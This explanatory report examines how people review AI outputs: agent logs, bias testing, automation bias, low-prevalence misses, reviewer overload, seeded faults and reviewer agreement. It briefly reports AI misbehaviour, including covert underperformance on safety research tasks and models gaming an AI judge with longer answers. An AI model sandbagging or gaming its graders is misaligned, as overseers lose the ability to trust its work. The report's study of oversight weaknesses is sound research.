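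The reviewer needs a log of every action, written by the surrounding software, not the agent. The agency should also keep a copy of the records from before the run, because a log entry like "delete note 4" doesn't show what note 4 contained.

The log also has to include the replies from other systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares two cases. In one, an agent ignores the error message and keeps retrying a failed request. In the other, an agent sends a valid request to an outside service that has changed. A user sees the same failure in both cases, but the first requires a change to the agent and the second a change to the connection.

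In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an AI annotator examined 96 agent runs, of which 95 had failed and one had reached the correct answer by a faulty procedure. One case isn't enough to estimate how often agents reach correct answers this way, especially when almost all the runs examined were failures.

Reading logs is slow. The failed runs of search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (word fragments that models process), or very roughly 50,000 words. The annotators started from passages that an AI model had picked out. Shorter runs are more manageable, and reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes checking each run for invented information.

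People who see the full record are fairly consistent about whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on this for 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. People are much less consistent about where a run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 computer science students look for the step that caused each failure. When two of them examined the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. If each failure has a single root step, at most one student in a disagreeing pair can be correct, so the students were right at most about 70% of the time on average.

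Logs are hard to review partly because they contain many mistakes that don't decide the result. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people inspected each of 1,373 steps in 50 failed runs. All three agreed on 331 errors besides those that caused the failures, or between six and seven per run, but their agreement on which steps were wrong was only moderate. Summaries make logs quicker to read, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that they can hide errors. A sensible compromise is for software to search every log for plainly serious actions, such as deletions and payments, and for people to read the steps around them.

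### Patterns across many outputs

Suppose an employer uses an AI product that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. Over a year it scores 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups. Group A averages 70 and group B averages 66, and scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points.

A reviewer who reads applications one at a time won't see a four-point gap between groups A and B. Every score comes with a plausible reason, and if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen applicant from group B outscores one from group A about 43% of the time. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 80, the gap means it will interview about 126 people from group A and 88 from group B.

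The gap becomes visible when someone compares group totals. The 95% confidence interval for a difference between two averages, with $n$ people in each group and standard deviation $s$, is

$$(\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B) \pm 1.96\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 500 applicants in each group, the gap is 4 ± 1.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With 20 in each group, it would be 4 ± 9.3 points, which is too uncertain to establish a difference. The employer also needs to know each applicant's group, but many employers either don't record it or withhold it from the people who review applications.

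Group totals don't explain the gap, since applicants in group A might have more relevant experience. Matched pairs help to separate the possibilities. The employer copies, say, 200 applications, changes only a detail associated with group membership in each copy, such as the name, and has the product score both versions. Because everything else is the same, the differences within pairs vary much less than the scores do. If those differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, 200 pairs measure the average effect of the name to within about 0.7 points. Some products give different scores to an identical application, so the employer should also score some unchanged applications twice.

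Matched pairs can miss unfairness caused by something other than the altered detail. If the product marks people down for career breaks, and group B has more of them, changing the names will have no effect. The employer then has to decide whether career breaks are relevant to the job, which neither test can settle.

The same approach works for agents. OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that staff noticed odd behaviour in single runs, and that this behaviour was then measured by comparing matched tasks.

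Comparison with an earlier period can also reveal a fault that nobody can confirm in single cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counted citations that matched no known work. Typing errors and gaps in databases produced such citations before language models existed, so a single unmatched citation proves little. The paper used the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. This method estimates how many citations are invented without identifying which ones, and the estimate would be wrong if ordinary errors had become more common for some other reason.

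### Faults that only later events reveal

A hiring score is partly a prediction of how well someone will do the job. A reviewer can immediately check whether the stated reasons match the application, but can't check the prediction until the person has done the job for a while.

One outcome rarely shows whether a predicted probability was right. If a product gives a benefit decision a 20% chance of reversal on appeal, a reversal doesn't make the prediction wrong. The agency has to look at many such predictions together. If the predictions are accurate, about 100 of every 500 decisions given a 20% chance should be reversed, and the number will usually fall between about 82 and 118. If tribunals reverse 150, the product is underestimating the risk.

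An employer that follows up outcomes learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed, so a product that wrongly rejects good people can look accurate. Interviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants would provide some evidence of whether this is happening.

Acting on a prediction can also change the result. If staff correct the decisions that the product rates as risky, fewer of those decisions will be reversed and the predictions will look too pessimistic. The agency should therefore record what staff did in response to each prediction. It should also record which version of the product made the prediction, because the supplier may have replaced that version by the time the outcomes are known.

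Later events can also lead reviewers to faults they could have caught from the start. If the benefits agency pulls the letters it sent to claimants whose appeals arrived late, it may quickly find the wrong deadlines. As with complaints, though, it can't calculate a fault rate this way.

| Type of fault | Evidence the reviewer needs | Is reviewing single outputs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, wrong tone, unsafe instruction, breach of a professional norm | The output, and knowledge of the field | Yes |
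| Invented fact or citation | The original source, or a search for it | Yes, if the reviewer has the source |
| Omission, such as a missing allergy | The full source, preferably with a list of facts to check | Yes in principle, but reviewers with the source still miss many |
| Harmful or improper step by an agent | A log of actions and replies, and the state of the records beforehand | Not from the final report; yes if the reviewer has the log for that run |
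| Unequal treatment of groups | Group totals and matched pairs | No |
| Wrong prediction | Outcomes for many predictions, including some cases the product rejected | No |

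## Why reviewers approve faulty outputs

Suppose the auditor now has the decision notice beside the letter. The notice gives the correct deadline, 7 March, but the letter gives 14 March. He could catch the error by comparing the two dates, but he may still approve the letter, partly because most of the letters he reads are fine. Psychologists have studied this reason for missed errors longer than any other.

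### Rare faults

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it in searches of mammograms and skin lesions, and in drivers looking for hazards.

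Those rates come from looking at pictures, but they suggest what could happen as an AI product improves. An auditor checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 faults if 500 outputs were faulty, and 3 if 10 were faulty. The better product still lets fewer faults through. But the auditor would log 465 faults before the improvement and 7 after it, and so would report a 66-fold improvement when the real one was 50-fold.

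Rarity seems to make people miss things in several ways. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking studies which found that people often never look directly at a rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people also fall into a habit of answering "nothing here" and press the key too soon. A clerk who has approved sixty good letters in a row could easily press the approve button too soon for the same reason.

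Dewis and colleagues suspected that people also stop paying attention because long runs without a target are boring. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

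Participants also took longer to decide that no target was there when their minds had wandered. So an agency that flags very quick approvals to find careless reviewers will miss some of them. A clerk who spends four minutes on a letter may have been thinking about something else for three of them. Fatigue may make this worse, but the experiment measured wandering attention and didn't compare rested participants with tired ones.

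It isn't certain how far these results apply to reading AI outputs. A person checking a letter reads sentences in order rather than scanning a display for a shape. The effect also doesn't appear in every visual task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, conclude from earlier work that the effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets, depends on how rare each kind of target is, not on how rare targets are overall. If the effect carries over to review, staff who correct clumsy greetings all day may be no more alert to a wrong deadline as a result.

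### When the machine has already answered

A reviewer of AI outputs also differs from a baggage screener because he already has an answer in front of him. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A clerk makes an error of commission if she approves a draft that gives the date as 14 March when the notice gives a different date, and an error of omission if she forgets to tell the claimant about a hardship payment because the draft didn't mention it.

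Automation bias is partly a reasonable response to a system's good record. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images in which a mock AI model had drawn boxes around supposed targets. The more accurate the model was, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong item. When the model was poor and people recognised this, they searched the images thoroughly. They saved effort when checking rarely found a mistake, but this made them more likely to miss the mistakes the model did make.

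Anchoring is a related bias in which a person's answer shifts towards the first one they see, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. A clerk writing from scratch has to work out the deadline, but a clerk editing a draft can accept 14 March because it looks all right.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures are better evidence that wrong suggestions bias radiologists than of how large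 the bias is in ordinary work, because the suggestions were simulated and a product that gave wrong ratings 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

A year later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, which resemble review.

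More recent trials have used chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

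Doctors offered unaltered chatbot advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if those doctors scored as usual on the other half, they lost about 28 points on the faulty ones. They had enough time, with more than 12 minutes per case, and using the chatbot was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

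However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the 14-point difference may have arisen because the second group missed out on good advice, not because bad advice misled them. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how the doctors would have done without advice.

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output hasn't necessarily deferred to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made a suggestion in every consultation, but only some of the doctors saw it. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, doctors would have made many of the errors that look like automation bias anyway, because doctors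 and AI often get the same cases wrong.

Researchers can also get a baseline by asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did this with people interpreting X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, or by 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks and readers also differed.

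How much reviewers defer to AI varies a lot between settings. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less on average than the correct ones. Asking reviewers whether they trust a product is therefore evidently a poor way to find out whether they will approve its mistakes. The same paper contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and more on correct advice than on incorrect. The dermatologists were classifying the kind of image they see at work, so they could form their own opinion.

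### More outputs than people can read

A reviewer with too little time is likely to skip the slowest checks first, such as opening the claimant's file to find the decision notice. If the benefits assistant drafted twice as many letters for the same number of staff, reviewers would have 90 seconds per letter instead of three minutes, which is enough time to read the letter but perhaps not to check it.

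Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company roughly reached that goal in the tenth month.

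The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

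Reviewers seem to have been overstretched in general, rather than less careful with AI-written code than with their colleagues' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a decline in human comments on code changes at 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review.

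The company's revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, didn't rise. It is tempting to conclude that the missing review was unnecessary. But somebody reverts a change only after noticing that something is wrong with it. The share of changes that end in a revert is roughly

$$\text{share reverted} = \text{share faulty} \times \text{share that review misses} \times \text{share later noticed and undone}$$

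Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 40% of those, and people later notice and revert half of the faulty changes that got through. Then 2% of all changes are reverted. If reviewers instead miss 80%, but people notice and revert only a quarter of what gets through because fewer of them know the code, the share reverted is still 2%. The share of changes with faults nobody has found, however, rises from 2% to 6%.

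He and colleagues give further reasons for caution about the flat revert rate. The company may have used AI for the safer changes, a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and reverts don't capture incidents or code that has become hard to maintain. They treat the flat rate as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which seems about right. A steady number of complaints to a benefits agency would be similarly limited evidence.

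None of this is experimental evidence on time pressure, since nobody randomly assigned reviewers to heavier loads. Individual reviewers may also skip things for good reasons. In a survey of health professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents said they checked about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. The survey can't show whether they were concentrating on the risky passages or getting careless. Respondents who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more.

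### Green's argument against oversight policies

If people often approve a machine's mistakes, a rule that requires a person to check the machine may do less than it promises. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

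1. Governments rely on human oversight to prevent the harms of algorithms.
2. This works only if people can in fact oversee algorithms, which the policies assume without checking.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them.
4. The policies nonetheless make faulty tools look safe to adopt, and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm the tools cause.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the tool.

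Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is also hard to deny for approval review, though a reviewer can be useful in other ways, such as by giving a claimant someone to explain things to. The third premise has drawn the most direct reply. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and looks for the conditions under which oversight works. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which summarises the resulting view, an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. A clerk who can't open the claimant's file lacks the relevant information, and one whose mind has wandered lacks self-control, even if she means well.

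The reply weakens the third premise, but it also partly supports Green, because many real reviewers don't meet the four conditions. In *Green*, a University of Michigan article, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The fourth premise is a claim about politics, so experiments on radiologists can't settle it. One could object that a weak check is better than none, since some agencies would adopt the same tools without any reviewer if the law didn't require one. That depends on whether the requirement makes adoption easier, as Green believes. His argument also works with a weaker third premise, that reviewers' ability varies widely and nobody has measured it in the agency concerned. On the evidence in this section, that weaker premise is true, and it supports his demand for evidence even if oversight sometimes works well.

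### The Swedish screening trial

Oversight with AI did work well in a large Swedish trial of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

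Most studies of review have to decide what counts as a fault by asking experts. Here, follow-up supplied much of the truth. If a woman got a cancer diagnosis between screenings, the screening had either missed the cancer or come too early to find it. Doctors call these interval cancers, and the trial's measure of sensitivity is the share of all the known cancers that screening found:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

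Epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening flagged, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity didn't come from raising more false alarms. The radiologists using AI also had less reading to do.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. This difference could be due to chance. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so the rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening and less from the drop in cancers found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise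 have surfaced only after the follow-up ended, or never have caused trouble.

The result is still impressive because fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, and the low-prevalence effect should be strongest when cancer is this rare. The AI may have counteracted the effect. It marked where radiologists should look, and its scores separated out a group of high-risk mammograms in which cancer was less rare.

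But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. If the AI is good enough, radiologists using it can find more cancers overall even if they accept most of its errors. So the trial is strong evidence against the idea that adding AI to expert judgement generally makes it worse, but only weak evidence against Green's third premise, which is about catching faults.

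### Remedies

In a trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, having doctors form a judgement before they saw the AI's answer, an obvious remedy for anchoring, did not produce better scores than showing them the answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues report the results in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

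The researchers didn't plant any errors, so this doesn't show that judging first is useless against wrong advice. The AI alone scored about 90%, so the doctors who relied on it were usually right to do so. Unexpectedly, the AI also seemed to anchor on the doctor's answer. When it received that answer first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. If an agency wants a second opinion from a model, it should keep the clerk's answer out of the model's input. The X-ray study suggests that wrong advice still does some harm when reviewers judge first. Judging first also takes the reviewer longer, and for drafted letters it would remove most of the reason for having a draft.

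There is better evidence for attaching warning signals to each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI were given six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark figure and the case-by-case signals together, the trial can't show which one helped. A green light on wrong advice could presumably make doctors more likely to accept it.

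Reviewers probably need training, but training isn't enough. The doctors in the 2025 trial all had 20 hours of training and still did worse with faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, though, so they might have done even worse without it. Telling people that the AI makes mistakes may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the participants who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others.

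There is less evidence for limiting caseloads. It comes from studies like that of He and colleagues, who recommend setting targets for how much human reviewers cover and how deeply, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. A limit makes careful reading possible, and a customer can write one into a contract. But the doctors who had 12 minutes per case show that time alone doesn't ensure careful reading.

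Rotating reviewers between tasks would make sense if boredom causes most misses of rare faults, as Dewis and colleagues suggest, but they didn't test it. Many other attempts to make people search harder have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, such as making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

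If reviewers must give a reason only when they reject a letter, approving becomes the easier option, which is the opposite of what the agency wants. If they must also give a reason for approving, "checked, all fine" will soon appear on every letter. It might be better to ask for a fact that the reviewer can get only by checking, such as the date on the decision notice. Experiments on visual search give some reason to doubt that even this would be enough. Becker and colleagues describe one in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, and the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare) vanished. When another team then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target, the effect came back.

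Seeded faults are known faulty outputs that someone places among real outputs. Airports in many countries use a version called Threat Image Projection, which superimposes a fake gun or bomb on the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't.

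Their own experiments suggest that seeding could help reviewers catch errors like the seeded ones, but perhaps not others. In the first, 102 students looked for a T in 250 displays, of which 10% contained one. Adding 50 more displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the original targets, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment there were two possible targets, and 80% of the seeded displays contained one of them. Detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. The students apparently learned to look for the target that was seeded most often. Seeding AI outputs with wrong deadlines may therefore do little to help reviewers notice missing allergies.

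Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies. The only one that worked was giving searchers bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen. The amount of seeding also matters. Becker and colleagues' first experiment used one seeded display for every five real ones. At that rate, the benefits agency would have to add 4,000 faulty letters a month, which would take 200 hours to read.

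### What a low override rate means

Far fewer seeded faults are enough to measure whether reviewers are paying attention, and this is probably their best use. The agency needs some such measure because the override rate can't provide it. If reviewers change an output only when they think it is faulty, then

$$\text{override rate} = f s + (1-f)(1-c)$$

where $f$ is the fault rate, $s$ is the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of faulty outputs they mark faulty) and $c$ is their specificity (the share of sound outputs they mark sound). The agency observes only the left-hand side, so it can't tell a low $f$ (a good product) from a low $s$ (inattentive reviewers).

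Two hypothetical agencies each produce 20,000 drafts a month. For simplicity, we assume that their staff never change a sound draft, so $c$ is 100%.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a fault | 2% (400) | 10% (2,000) |
| Share of faulty drafts that staff catch | 90% | 18% |
| Drafts overridden | 360 | 360 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Faulty letters sent | 40 | 1,640 |
| Seeded faults caught, out of 100 | about 90 | about 18 |

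The override logs are the same, but agency B sends out 41 times as many faulty letters. Mixing 100 seeded drafts into each month's work reveals the difference and takes only about five hours of reading.

The agency can then estimate the product's fault rate by dividing the override rate by the share of seeded faults that staff caught. For agency B, that is 1.8% divided by 0.18, or 10%. Because staff caught 18 of 100 seeded faults, the 95% interval for the share they catch runs from about 12% to 27%, which puts the fault rate between about 7% and 15%. The estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is much too high for the reassuring explanation to be true.

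The software has to hold back the seeded drafts after approval so that they never reach a claimant, and the agency has to leave them out of the product's fault count. Staff mustn't be able to recognise the seeded drafts, so the agency should make them from ordinary drafts for claimants whose files are on the system. If staff also edit sound letters for style, only the edits that correct a fault should count as overrides in this calculation.

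Above all, the seeded faults have to resemble the product's real ones and be about as hard to spot. If every seeded letter gives a deadline of 31 February, staff will catch nearly all of the errors, but the agency still won't know whether they would notice a wrong but plausible date, such as 14 March.

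## How far reviewers agree, and what AI judges add

Suppose a second auditor reads the same 400 drafts without seeing the first auditor's verdicts. Either auditor's verdicts can be inconsistent, meaning another reviewer would have judged the same draft differently, or consistent but wrong. Comparing the two sets of verdicts mostly reveals inconsistency.

### Three measures of agreement

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails |
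|---|---|---|
| **First auditor passes** | 380 | 8 |
| **First auditor fails** | 8 | 4 |

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that got the same verdict from both auditors, here 384 of 400 drafts, or 96%. That is only slightly above chance. Each auditor failed just 12 drafts, and if each had picked 12 at random, they would still have agreed on about 94%, because both would have passed nearly everything.

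Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen calculated $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance, by assuming that two people pass and fail outputs at random, but at their usual rates. Each auditor passes 97% and fails 3%, so $p_e$ is 0.97² + 0.03², or 0.942, and kappa is about 0.31.

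Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different $p_e$. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that reviewers guess only on the hard outputs, and that there are few of these when nearly all the verdicts are the same. With two possible verdicts, and $\pi$ as the average share that the reviewers fail,

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

This gives 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.058, and an AC1 of about 0.96.

The two statistics differ because faults are rare. Chance could explain 94.2 of the 96 percentage points of agreement under Cohen's assumption, but only 5.8 under Gwet's. If half of the drafts had been faulty and the auditors had still disagreed on 16, with each flagging eight that the other passed, both statistics would have been 0.92.

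Neither kappa nor AC1 is a good summary on its own. Kappa is unstable here, since it would have risen from 0.31 to 0.44 if both auditors had failed just two of the drafts they disagreed on. AC1 can be high by chance, since two auditors who each failed 3% of drafts at random would score about 0.94. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports AC1 values of 0.91 to 0.99 for 17,428 judgements by human reviewers of AI agents' work. To interpret such values, a reader needs to know how often the reviewers rejected anything.

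The agency should publish the four counts in the table, along with the auditors' agreement on faults. When one auditor failed a draft, the other also failed it in only 4 of 12 cases (33%). This figure is imprecise because it comes from few drafts, but it describes the problem better than 0.31 or 0.96 does.

### Better rubrics and clearer cases

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, had people check AI-written instructions for everyday tasks, such as selling a share of an apartment or glazing nuts in a slow cooker. The annotators compared each set of steps with a reference version and listed any "critical failure", meaning a departure serious enough to stop someone from achieving the goal. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of reviewers:

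$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

For the two auditors' table, alpha is about the same as kappa.

In early pilots with 300 annotations, alpha was 0.273. Many annotators treated any difference from the reference as critical. Others overlooked obvious failures in text that read smoothly, such as instructions to cut a board into five equal pieces and then put the largest piece on top. The researchers rewrote the training materials and added examples on either side of the line between harmless and critical differences. They then used a short qualification test to choose the three candidates who understood the task best. In the final round of 200 examples, alpha was 0.593.

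Since all of this changed at once, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the better rubric and how much from the choice of people. A qualification test also selects people who see the task as the researchers do. That is reasonable if the researchers' definition is good, but the higher alpha doesn't show that it is.

Agreement also depends on what reviewers have to report. When Chang and colleagues required annotators to agree on where the first failure occurred, as well as whether there was one, alpha fell to 0.307. So the benefits agency should calculate its fault rate from a yes-or-no verdict on each letter, and treat the reviewer's note about the faulty sentence as extra information for the supplier.

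Some tasks are much harder to agree on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion. This was sensible, since partners might agree only because one had persuaded the other.

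Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. After discussion, they agreed on 49% of all preferences, so discussion alone didn't help. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised agreement to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons. These steps seem to have worked mainly by identifying proposals on which people already agreed. That is useful for building a test set, but an agency has to include difficult letters when it calculates its fault rate.

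Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 37% of cases, better materials might have fixed the problem: one person had misread the proposal, the text confused both of them, it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question, or one person didn't know about earlier work. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Rewording a rubric won't settle those disagreements unless someone with authority decides which view it should adopt.

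### Adjudication and shared mistakes

In adjudication, a third person decides the cases where two reviewers disagree. For the 400 drafts, this would mean reading 16 more letters. If the same dispute keeps coming up, the agency should add a line about it to the rubric.

Adjudication can't correct a mistake that both reviewers made. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 of 100 faulty letters. If their misses are independent, they both catch the same 49, disagree on 42 and both miss 9, so a perfect adjudicator brings the number caught to 91. If they instead miss the same 30 letters, they agree perfectly, which leaves nothing to adjudicate, and the number stays at 70.

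The auditors' table fits very different fault rates for the same reason. If the adjudicator found all 16 disputed drafts sound, there might be only 4 faulty drafts in the sample, or 1%. If all 16 were faulty and the auditors missed faults independently, there would be about 36 faulty drafts (9%), including 16 that neither auditor caught. Each auditor would have caught about a third of the faulty drafts.

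Shared mistakes are likely when an output has an attractive feature that isn't under review, such as length or a confident tone. Chang and colleagues saw this when they trained models to earn good grades from an AI judge. Without a control on length, the models wrote instructions 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the reference, and the researchers attribute the rise in their scores to gaming. Changing the judge doesn't necessarily reveal such a bias. In a separate check, judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all ranked a set of models in the same order. This is good evidence that none of them favoured its own family, but they would also have agreed if they had all rewarded the same irrelevant feature.

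### Correcting the fault rate for reviewers' mistakes

If the agency knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct the fault rate they report. Let $\theta$ be the true fault rate and $p$ the share of outputs that reviewers mark faulty. Like the override rate, $p$ includes both the faults they catch and the sound outputs they wrongly mark. Solving the override-rate formula for the true fault rate, with $p$ in place of the override rate, gives the correction:

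$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

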